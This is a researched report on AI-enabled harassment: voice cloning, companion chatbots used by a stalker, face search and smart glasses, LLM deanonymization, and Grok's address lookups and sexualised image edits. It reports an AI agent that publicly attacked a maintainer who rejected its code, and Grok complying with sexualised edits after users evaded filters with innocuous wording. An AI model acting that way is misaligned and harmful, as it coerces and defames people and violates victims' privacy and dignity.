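Voice cloning uses an embedding, as face search does. A minute of sound recorded at 16,000 measurements a second contains 960,000 numbers. A model called a speaker encoder reduces them to a few hundred that describe the voice, including its pitch and tone. The encoder learns to produce similar numbers for clips of the same speaker, whatever the words.

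A second model, the speech generator, trains on transcribed recordings, each paired with the embedding of the person speaking. It learns to read out any text in the voice that an embedding describes. If E is the encoder and G is the generator, then

speech = G(text, E(recording))

The recording can be short because the generator has already learned from other speakers how people pronounce words, pause and breathe. Some newer systems give the generator the recording itself instead of a single embedding. With a longer recording, a company can also fine-tune the generator on one speaker.

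Voice-cloning software takes a recording of a person and a written text, and produces audio of the text in that person's voice. A film studio can use it to dub an actor's lines into Spanish in her own voice. A man who is losing his speech to motor neurone disease can record himself while he still can, then later type sentences for the software to say in that voice. A forger can use it to produce a recording of someone saying words they never said. The software does the same calculation in each case, and it can be used without the speaker's knowledge.

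Politicians have both used this technology and been targeted with it. GZERO Media noted in 2024 that Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, had used AI to deliver a campaign speech from prison. In Indonesia, fake audio made a political backer seem to scold the candidate Anies Baswedan.

### ElevenLabs and its limits

The British startup ElevenLabs released a test version of its voice tool in January 2023. Its website suggested voice-overs for news bulletins, books and videos, according to ForkLog, and any registered user could clone a voice by uploading a sample longer than a minute.

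Within days, 4chan users were posting clips of cloned celebrity voices. Vice found racist and other offensive clips in voices that sounded like the actor Emma Watson and the podcaster Joe Rogan, and Gizmodo found misogynistic and transphobic abuse in the voices of anime and video game characters. AFP reported in *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) that many posts mentioned ElevenLabs and that some users said the company had banned them. On 30 January ElevenLabs said it was seeing increasing misuse, though most people were using the tool well.

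Two days later, the company announced that free users could no longer create custom voices, that it would release a tool for detecting AI-made audio, and that it would ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

Charging for cloning makes users easier to trace and means that banned users have to pay again to return. But none of the three limits involved checking whether the speaker had agreed, and detection and bans come too late for a person whose colleagues have already heard the clip. The price was not much of an obstacle either. In 2024, GZERO's reporter paid $22 for a plan that included a more exact form of cloning, and made a copy of his own voice.

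There is weak evidence of harm after the limits. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023), a machine-written entry in a public list of AI incidents, describes a voice actor who found a clone of her voice in a sexually explicit scene in October 2023. According to the entry, ElevenLabs did not give her a satisfactory response.

The 4chan clips were direct misuse. Nothing in the company's list of uses suggested imitating people without permission, but the tool accepted anyone's voice, and the press had been writing about deepfakes for five years. A voice company already has most of what it needs to check consent. It could ask the user to read a random sentence aloud, then compare the voice embedding of that recording with the embedding of the uploaded sample. People who have already lost their speech would have trouble with this check, so they would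 need another way to prove who they are.

### The Pikesville recording

In January 2024 a recording spread through the community around Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. It sounded like the principal, Eric Eiswert, complaining about Black students' test-taking abilities and disparaging Jewish people. One Instagram account that shared it had more than 340,000 followers, according to The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper. The school received a large number of angry calls, and police patrolled Eiswert's home because of threats.

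Eiswert said from the start that he believed the recording was fake, and experts who analysed it concluded that AI had generated it. Police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, more than three months after the clip appeared. The authorities alleged that Darien acted because Eiswert had told him the school would not renew his contract, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The concerns about Darien included an allegation that he had paid his roommate $1,900 of school money under the pretence that the roommate was coaching girls' soccer.

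Unlike a pornographic fake, this recording could do damage only if people believed it. The experts' conclusion therefore helped Eiswert, but it came too late to prevent the threats. Fake audio is easier to pass off as real than fake video, because there is no face to examine and listeners expect a secret recording to be muffled.

In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disrupting school operations, a misdemeanour, and a judge sentenced him to four months in jail. In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict him but does not admit guilt. Darien's original charges had included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. The county's chief prosecutor supported a Maryland bill that year against using AI to impersonate people, but legislators did not pass it.

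Eiswert sued the school system and Darien, alleging that the school system had failed to vet Darien properly and had refused to correct the record about the clip. They settled, but the terms are not in the court records. Eiswert became principal of another school in the county.

Darien's penalty in the recording case was four months, but he is now serving a 20-year federal sentence for sexually exploiting boys. Investigators found evidence of the exploitation while searching his devices, and a judge sentenced him in November 2026, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

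If the prosecutors' account is right, this too was direct misuse. Newsday does not name the program, so nobody can compare its advertising with what happened. A colleague with a grievance can easily get a recording of someone's voice and knows which accusation would do the most damage.

### Chatbots that posed as a stalker's victim

Starting in 2008, James Florence, an information technology worker in Massachusetts, harassed women he knew. He pasted their faces onto nude bodies, took over their accounts and impersonated them online. In 2023 he began using chatbots too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), in which he admitted the charges, describes at least three chatbots on two platforms that posed as one of the women. The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) identifies her as a university professor and his former friend, and the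 platforms as CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI.

Such platforms let people design companion chatbots for themselves or others to talk to. Each chatbot is a general language model given a written role. Whether the character is an invented detective or a real woman, the platform gives the model the same kinds of information before every reply: the character's description, stored facts, the recent conversation and the user's latest message. The model then continues in character.

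Florence began with the persona, the description of the character a chatbot plays. He supplied the professor's name, picture and job, and the chatbot's public page on JanitorAI invited users to seduce her.

Companion chatbots also have to store facts about a character so that details such as its home town stay the same between conversations. According to an affidavit from the time of his arrest, cited in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*, Florence entered the professor's real date of birth, address, education, hobbies and usual clothes, as well as her husband's job and the date of her mother's death. These details made the imitation more convincing, and anyone who asked the chatbot could learn them.

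Florence also exploited the intimate conversation that such platforms sell, telling the chatbots to answer "yes" if a user asked whether the woman they impersonated was sexually adventurous. If someone asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?" The users presumably knew they were talking to software, but some may have thought she had set it up herself.

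Because the chatbots were public, strangers could talk to them at any hour without further work from Florence. In 2017 he had tried something similar by hand, with a Craigslist advertisement for casual sex that appeared to come from her. Sending strangers to a woman in her own name therefore predated the chatbots, and the platforms could have known about it.

The Guardian reports that strangers pulled into her driveway and parked outside the house because the chatbots had invited them. The statement of facts says only that a chatbot could give out the address. Florence had also posted her address and fake nude pictures on other sites, so some visitors may have found it there. She and her husband put up cameras and hung sleigh bells on their door handles, and she began carrying pepper spray.

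A federal judge sentenced Florence to nine years in prison on 23 July 2025, after he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) reports more than a dozen victims and over 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms. The sentence covers the whole campaign, so it gives little indication of how a court would punish the use of the chatbots alone.

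Making a chatbot impersonate a woman without her consent was direct misuse. The wider campaign was recombination, since Florence combined the chatbots with stolen photographs, fake nudes and private information. He had worked at software companies and used his expertise to hide his identity, but he needed little of it to set up the chatbots. A UI-bound attacker, limited to the product's ordinary interface, could have filled in the same descriptions.

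CrushOn.ai advertised sexual conversation without filters, which made abusive uses easy to predict. Its rules banned pictures of real people, including those "you may personally know", so its makers had evidently thought about users copying acquaintances. But the most dangerous thing Florence supplied was text that included a real street address. An invented character seldom needs one, and a platform could check for it before letting strangers talk to the character.

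### Companions modelled on real people

Florence had also given My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, an appearance that closely resembled the professor in one of her photographs, apparently for his own use. Many companion apps now let users upload a photograph as an ordinary feature, either as the companion's profile picture or sometimes as a reference for generating new pictures. If the app can generate sexual pictures from the photograph, it is also a tool for making SNCII.

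Indicator reported that one such app, Linky AI, advertised on Meta's platforms that users could build digital girlfriends resembling "a friend, colleague, or ex". Given that advertisement, the company should have expected customers to copy people they knew. The app took in about $700,000 in a month from purchases in the Apple and Google stores, and also hosted crude imitations of at least a dozen well-known people.

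Indicator counted almost 500 companion apps in app stores. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites an earlier count of 337 in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Grace Brigham of the University of Washington and her colleagues warned in a working paper that many of these apps do too little to stop users from copying a real person without consent. Her team also studied how advertisements on Meta's platforms promote this use, according to the UW Security Lab's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*.

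Little research could show how many people do such copying, and the fact that an app permits it is not evidence of the number. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, searched more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six of them looked at a single companion app, Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier.

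McGlynn and colleagues argue that much of the harm comes from how companies design their platforms and set their rules. Platforms often forbid harassment, they write, but some do not look for it, and users get most of the blame. The Florence case partly supports them, since Florence used the service despite the platform's rule. But he was also a determined stalker who had stalked without chatbots for 15 years, so a better platform would have removed only one of his methods.

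### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a software account, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The model takes its instructions and the latest events as input and chooses an action. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input.

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because it came from an AI agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026) and "gatekeeping" (404 Media).

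Shambaugh examined the agent's behaviour in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on his website, The Shamblog. The attack was about 1,100 words long and contained obvious factual errors. He believes it was meant to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work and record its dealings with other developers. When the agent reported a comment, the operator said, they usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

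The operator also published the agent's personality file, which works much like a companion chatbot's persona. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down if it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instructions to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

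It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program whose standard personality file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. Some of the file reads like AI writing, but other parts have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them.

The best evidence that the agent acted autonomously is its activity on GitHub. Records that The Shamblog analysed show it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack was published eight hours in. No person keeps up that schedule, so software almost certainly produced most of the activity. But the records do not include the operator's private messages, and one short instruction would have been enough to start the attack.

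Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He was the target of the attack, but he lists evidence against his own view, including that nobody can verify the operator's story. He also thinks who was behind the attack matters less than people suppose, since an agent that can do this unprompted would be easy to direct at someone on purpose.

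If the operator ordered the attack, it was recombination, because the agent combined research on a person with writing and publishing. If nobody ordered it, the case does not fit any of the three routes well, since each requires somebody who wanted the harm. The agent was meant to fix bugs, but the operator had also given it a blog, a quarrelsome character and permission to answer people unsupervised, so a public quarrel with a named developer was foreseeable.

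Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He recognised the author as an agent, so he did not have to fear that an obsessed stranger would come to his house, and he published his own account the same day. Even so, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident with quotations from him that an AI tool had invented, and then withdrew it for that reason.

Holding anyone responsible was harder. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive, but the operator remained anonymous.

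## Identifying strangers with smart glasses and language models, 2020 to 2026

James Florence could give his chatbots a woman's address because he already knew her. Between 2020 and 2026, tools for searching faces and reading text made it much easier to find a stranger's name, and sometimes their home address, from just a face seen on a train or the words of an anonymous forum post.

### Face search for the public and for the police

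FindFace searched one social network. PimEyes, which two Polish programmers started in 2017, searches pictures from the open web, including news sites, company pages, blogs and pornography sites, but not the big social networks. A user uploads a photo of a face and gets back pictures of similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. PimEyes doesn't supply names, but the linked pages often include them.

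In 2022, a subscription with full results from the face search engine PimEyes cost about $30 a month. Its owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, told The New York Times that customers were supposed to search only for themselves or for people who had agreed. The company trusted them to follow that rule. Its software already compares faces, so it could have asked each customer for a live selfie and compared it with the uploaded picture, but it would have lost anyone who was paying to look up other people.

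In *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), Kashmir Hill describes a man who used the face search engine PimEyes to find the real names of women in pornography, as FindFace users had done in 2016. He then searched for his female Facebook friends and found naked pictures of some of them. The software engineer Cher Scarlett used PimEyes as its owner intended, by searching for her own face, and found explicit pictures from a traumatic episode when she was 19. Anyone with a photograph of her could have found them. In 2023, 404 Media reported on a TikTok account whose owner entertained followers by using off-the-shelf face search to name ordinary people in other people's videos.

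PimEyes began blocking searches for children's faces in October 2023, which shows that it could restrict whom customers looked for. Adults who want to be removed from the results must ask for this themselves, which requires knowing that PimEyes exists and sending it a photograph and an identity document.

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a similar search to the police. By the time The New York Times reported on the company in January 2020, Clearview had copied more than three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube and other sites, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its app in the previous year. Clearview had also let investors and their friends try the app. One of them, the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis, saw his daughter having dinner with a man and used the app to identify him. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its face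 database to most private companies and individuals in the United States.

Limiting face search to the police reduces the number of possible stalkers, but individual officers can still misuse it. In 2024 an officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after his department found that he had been looking up people for personal reasons and entering real case numbers to hide it. His chief had noticed an unusually high number of searches, many of them for pictures from social media instead of security cameras. The misuse was discovered only because someone with authority over the officer read the search records, and PimEyes customers have no such supervisor.

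### I-XRAY

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, posted a video of a system they called I-XRAY. One of them looked at a stranger through Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses, and a phone soon showed the stranger's name and other personal details. They tried it on classmates and on people in the Boston subway, and in one scene they pretended to have met a woman before.

The students didn't need to invent any of the main parts.

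| Part | Ordinary use | What it added | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera glasses | Taking pictures and video hands-free | A stranger's face, without anyone raising a phone | Any idea who the stranger was |
| PimEyes | Finding where one's own picture appears | Web pages showing the same face | A way to pick out the right name |
| Language model | Summarising text | The name that best fitted those pages | The pages and the address |
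| People-search site | Tracing old friends or checking a tenant | Addresses, phone numbers and relatives | A way to start from a face |

This is a simple case of recombination. Each maker could truthfully say that its own product did not turn a passing stranger's face into a home address. Meta sold a camera that could not recognise anyone, and PimEyes found pictures but did not supply addresses. People-search sites compile public records, but customers normally have to know a name first. The language model processed the text it was given.

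The language model was the only new part. Acquisti and his colleagues had linked webcam photographs to Facebook profiles by 2011, and a patient stalker in 2020 could have opened the PimEyes results, worked out the name and typed it into a people-search site. The model read the results and worked out the name automatically, so the whole process could run while the stranger was still there.

According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, Meta responded by emphasising that a small white light on the frame shows when the glasses are recording. The light does not show bystanders whether the wearer is looking up their identity. Some people also physically disable it to film covertly, according to Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026).

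Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release their code, and they published advice on how to remove oneself from face search and people-search sites. Their video shows that the combination can work, but a video made to attract attention is poor evidence of how often it fails. The earlier problem of lookalikes also gets worse when each step relies on the one before. If the face search returns the wrong woman, the later steps will find the wrong woman's address, and the result will show no sign of uncertainty.

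Of the four makers, Meta was the least involved in the identification, since the search would have worked with a photograph from any phone. But Meta could also most easily put all the parts into a single product, because it already had the glasses, the language model and a social network full of names and faces.

### NameTag

Meta considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical problems and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). That November, it also shut down the system that recognised faces in Facebook photographs.

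On 13 February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was again planning to add facial recognition to its smart glasses, perhaps within the year. The feature, called Name Tag inside the company, would let a wearer identify people and ask Meta's AI assistant about them. Meta was still deciding whom it should recognise. MacRumors lists two options: people the wearer already knew through a Meta service, and strangers with a public account on one, such as Instagram. The feature reportedly would not work on everyone. But EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, so either version could have affected many bystanders.

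An internal Meta document from May 2025 proposed releasing Name Tag first at a conference for blind people, which Meta did not do. The document also recommended launching "during a dynamic political environment", when groups that Meta expected to attack the feature would be busy with other concerns. The company told the newspaper that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything.

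The privacy group EPIC (2026) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and nine states the same day, asking them to stop the plan. It warned that wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship, support groups and medical clinics. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Ron Wyden. They wrote that a wearer might scan thousands of faces in a day, and that bystanders would have no practical way to consent or even to know. They asked whether wearers could upload pictures of people for the glasses to recognise, and how Meta would check that those people had agreed. Consumer Federation of America's *Over 60 Civil Society Groups Oppose Meta’s Plan to Integrate Facial Recognition* announced that 64 organisations had joined the opposition.

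On 4 June *WIRED* reported that much of the system was already on people's phones, though none of it was switched on. In January Meta had added core components to the glasses' companion app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. A version from May appeared to rename the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met".

The same day, a security researcher who writes as Buchodi published *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026). The analysis describes three models, which find a face, crop and straighten it, and turn it into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Buchodi started the software by hand and gave it a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. When the phone's gallery of embeddings was empty, the app saved the cropped face and its embedding in a folder named "NameTagsPending".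 After Buchodi added one matching embedding to the gallery, the app reported that it had recognised Foucault.

Buchodi acknowledged the test's limits. The feature did not run on an ordinary account, one of its screens was missing, and Buchodi never saw Meta send anyone's identity to the phone. The test therefore shows that the feature's main parts worked, but not that Meta was secretly identifying people.

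Any system that recognises a wearer's friends has to compute an embedding for each passer-by to tell whether he is one of them, but it could then delete the embeddings of strangers. The dormant code kept them in the folder of unknown faces, even after the phone restarted, so a wearer might have been able to attach a name to a stranger weeks later. Each embedding took up 8,192 bytes, so a phone could store those of 100,000 strangers in less than a gigabyte, not counting the pictures.

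Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels told *WIRED* that the code was only evidence that the company was exploring such features, and that "nothing has shipped to consumers". Meta also said it was "not building a central face database". Critics could answer that the code had reached consumers' phones, although no consumer could use it.

An update on 5 June, one day after *WIRED*'s story appeared, removed nearly all of the code, including the models and the "Person recognized" alerts. EFF, which had examined the code to check *WIRED*'s findings, credited public anger for the reversal. Meta denied that the timing was related to the story, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The company gave no other explanation for the timing.

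Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said that Meta had not made a final decision and could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) lists some of the ten questions that *WIRED* said Meta declined to answer, including whether Meta had already built a database of face profiles, how long the app would keep the faces of unrecognised people, and whether it would send those faces to Meta.

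In July, after the code was gone, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said the company was still exploring face identification (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He said the most common request from blind people was to know who was in the room, and that they wanted the glasses to recognise people they knew, not a central database of faces. A group of veterans with brain injuries had made a similar request because they struggled to remember whom they were talking to and how they knew them.

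The benefit to blind people is real, as the three senators acknowledged in their letter. Sighted people don't need permission to recognize who has walked in, and blind people may reasonably want the same. The disagreement is mostly about the gallery, the set of faces that the system searches for a match. Bosworth's examples require a gallery only of people the wearer knows, perhaps people who have agreed to be included, rather than every public account on Instagram.

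Matching against a small set of stored faces would also produce fewer errors, as it does in photo tagging, though glasses would scan many more faces than photo tagging does. At one false match per million comparisons, a wearer who passes 1,000 people a day and has 500 contacts stored would get a wrong name about once every two days (1,000 × 500/1,000,000 = 0.5 a day). Accuracy matters especially to blind users, because they can't look at the person to check.

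Even a gallery limited to acquaintances could be misused if wearers could add people themselves. Someone could photograph women outside a clinic, store their faces, and get an alert on meeting one of them elsewhere, without learning her name. The senators' question about uploaded pictures therefore matters as much as the one about Instagram.

In August, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) described a newly published patent for a system that would recognise the guests at a dinner party and make a highlight reel of the evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is weak evidence of Meta's plans, but it shows how ordinary the intended use can be. In September Meta announced glasses without cameras, which *Meta Connect 2026* (Techsponential, 2026) calls the company's answer to privacy concerns, but these don't protect people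 who meet someone wearing glasses with cameras.

Senators Wyden and Markey opened an inquiry into the glasses on 29 October. Yildirim (2026), in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, quotes their allegation that Meta had identified risks to bystanders and vulnerable people before it launched its first glasses in 2021. The senators asked Meta to respond before Thanksgiving with details of its safety testing and human rights checks. If the allegation is right, Meta knew about these risks three years before I-XRAY.

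### What ordinary writing gives away

A language model can identify people without a picture. It has learned from a huge amount of text which words go with which places, jobs and ages. Someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane at some junctions. The writer hasn't named the city and may not know the phrase is unusual elsewhere.

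In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and three colleagues at ETH Zurich made the first broad measurement of how well language models can infer personal details from what people write. They gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, such as location, age, income and occupation. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The model cost a hundredth as much as human readers and was 240 times as fast. A guess counted as right if it matched the label a person had assigned after reading the comments, so the study measured how closely models match careful readers and couldn't detect cases where both were wrong.

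Facts like these don't identify anyone on their own, but together they quickly narrow the possibilities. Suppose a writer lives in a country of 300 million people, in a city with one in 500 of them. That leaves 600,000 people. If one in 3,000 is a vet, 200 remain, and if one in 100 of those plays the cello, two remain. The calculation assumes the facts are unrelated, but real clues are often more specific than these. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed long ago that a postcode, a date of birth and a gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans.

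In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, models that could zoom in on parts of a picture while reasoning about it. Within days people were posting examples of ChatGPT using details in a photograph, such as a menu, a shopfront or a street, to work out where it was taken. The technology site TechCrunch pointed out that nothing stopped a user from trying this on a stranger's Instagram story, and that OpenAI had not discussed the problem in its safety report on the models.

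The alarm over o3's ability to locate photographs was partly about something older models could already do. When TechCrunch compared o3 with an older model that lacked its image reasoning, the older model often reached the same answer, and o3 was sometimes wrong. But *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), a study of 50 photographs of people in private-looking settings, found that o3 came within a mile of the right place in 60% of cases. That is far too imprecise to find one house in a city, though it may be enough for a former partner who knows what the person's car looks like.

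OpenAI replied that the ability helped with accessibility, research and emergency response. It said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private information and had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. Those safeguards apply more directly to identifying people in a picture than to working out where it was taken, and a holiday photograph contains little to indicate that the user is a stalker.

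### From pseudonym to name

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) went beyond the personal details in Staab's study and tested whether models could identify the person. The researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person for 226 users, or 67%, and the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

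Recall is the share of all targets the system correctly identifies, here 226 out of 338. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, here 226 out of 251, or 90%. A harasser may care mostly about recall, but precision matters too, because a harasser acting on these answers would have abused 25 people in place of the intended targets.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They therefore also tested the agent on transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details to protect the people interviewed. Lermen and colleagues judged that the agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It apparently got two wrong and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Nobody can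 fully confirm the nine without asking the scientists.

For larger groups, the researchers built a system that compared profiles against a fixed set of candidates and could decline to name a match when its confidence was low. It linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile when set so that 99% of the matches it made were correct. The best older method linked 0.1%. Much of the improvement came from using a language model to reason about the most likely candidates, since similarity search alone found only 4.4%. Matching the same person's accounts across different film discussions on Reddit was far harder, and the system found only 2.8% of them at the same precision.

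The 99% figure depends on every target being among the candidates, but harassers often won't know whether their target has a LinkedIn page. If all of 1,000 targets were among the candidates, the system would make about 451 correct matches and five wrong ones. If only 100 were, and wrong guesses stayed equally common, it would make about 45 correct matches and still five wrong ones, so precision would fall to roughly 90%.

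Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab that the models mainly reduce the time and money needed to identify someone. A skilled investigator could have noticed the same clues but would have needed hours. Pseudonyms protected most people because few of them were worth that much of an investigator's time. Now that an attempt costs a few dollars, that protection is much weaker. The researchers did not publish their agent or its instructions. They measured what the technology can do, and it remains unknown how often harassers use it this way.

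### Chatbots that give out addresses

A stalker who knows a person's name may be able to get their home address from a chatbot. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism asked Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct current home addresses for ten of them, old addresses for seven and workplaces for four. In many of the other cases it gave details of people with the same name, which could lead a stalker to the wrong person.

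Grok had also done this in public. In November 2025, after Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a picture of his front lawn on X, a user asked Grok where it was, and Grok replied with a street address in Florida. Grok's replies on X appear under the original post, where a target's angriest followers are likely to see them, whereas an answer in a private chat reaches only the person who asked.

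Most of the addresses were already available on people-search sites and in property records. In Douglas's terms, the people in Futurism's test lost their obscurity, which had depended on their addresses taking effort to find. A chatbot with web search removes most of that effort and can combine several sources into one answer, even if its maker never thought of it as a people-search service.

xAI, the company that makes Grok, already prohibited using it to violate someone's privacy, but in these cases the rule did not stop the chatbot from answering. The company did not respond to Futurism's request for comment. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined to provide addresses when Futurism tried similar requests, so xAI's competitors had found a way to refuse. Refusing has a cost, since people also ask for addresses to send a wedding invitation or serve legal papers. Those users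 can still go to a people-search site, and so can a stalker.

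## Grok's image editing on X, 2025 to 2026

Grok's public replies on X can contain pictures as well as addresses. From spring 2025, a user could tag @Grok, the chatbot's account, in a reply to a stranger's photograph and describe a change. The account posted the altered picture in the same thread.

### From May to December 2025

The most detailed history comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation of xAI and its sister company X Corp., which runs the social network. According to the office's report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI let the @Grok account post generated images in March 2025 and edit existing ones about a month later. By early May, users were asking it to undress women. 404 Media reported on 6 May that the account was doing this in public, and the results typically showed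 the women in bikinis or lingerie.

In July xAI switched to a new model, Grok Imagine, which better preserved a person's face in an edited picture. That helps someone trying out a haircut, but it also makes fakes more convincing. In August xAI added a "Spicy" setting for sexual videos. When a reporter for The Verge tried it, the software produced topless clips of Taylor Swift, though the reporter had not asked for nudity.

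On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, so nobody else saw the result unless the user shared it. Most of the pictures that caused the outcry came from the @Grok account, which had been able to edit photographs for about eight months.

The timing suggests that publicity mattered at least as much as the new button. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. His post didn't start the practice, since xAI says it began investigating sexual images on 28 December, but it showed a very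 large audience what the account could do.

### Why the feature suited harassers

Users could have Grok edit a photograph the victim had already posted, so they did not have to find or upload one. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. When users tagged the account in a reply, they were replying to someone else's post 97.5% of the time. That figure includes ordinary questions, but at least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images.

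The public reply then delivered the fake to the victim and her followers. It also showed other readers that the request had worked and how to word their own. Edits were free, so users could try one on impulse. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images, an average of between two and three per requesting user. The collection was incomplete, so some users had probably requested more.

The last weakness was that the account seldom refused. xAI told the Canadian investigators that "adversarial users" had got around its safeguards with harmless-sounding words. Some users did, but Bouchaud also found plainly worded sexual requests beneath a picture that a teenager had posted of herself, and the account complied in all the examples in the report. xAI's filters checked requests for words such as "child", so they couldn't detect that a request involved a child if the user wrote only "her" and the photograph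 showed a 14-year-old girl.

On 8 January xAI limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users. According to xAI, it also started blocking sexualised edits of identifiable people that day. By 13 and 14 January, the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from more than half to about 10%. Because both changes were made on the same day, these figures can't show how much each contributed.

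### How many images?

Three groups counted the images on X. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of these were sexualised, and 101 of the sexualised images likely showed children. From this sample, CCDH estimated a total of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that likely showed children. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, while AI Forensics gave a percentage but no total.

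| Count | Dates of the images examined | Number examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Women, in images that an AI model judged sexual | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |

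Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only women and describe their estimate as conservative, while CCDH included men and children and counted any swimwear. In Bouchaud's data, 81% of the images with minimal clothing showed women, so women in minimal clothing made up 43% of all the images (0.53 × 0.81), close to the 41% in The New York Times. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since the dates and the AI models were different.

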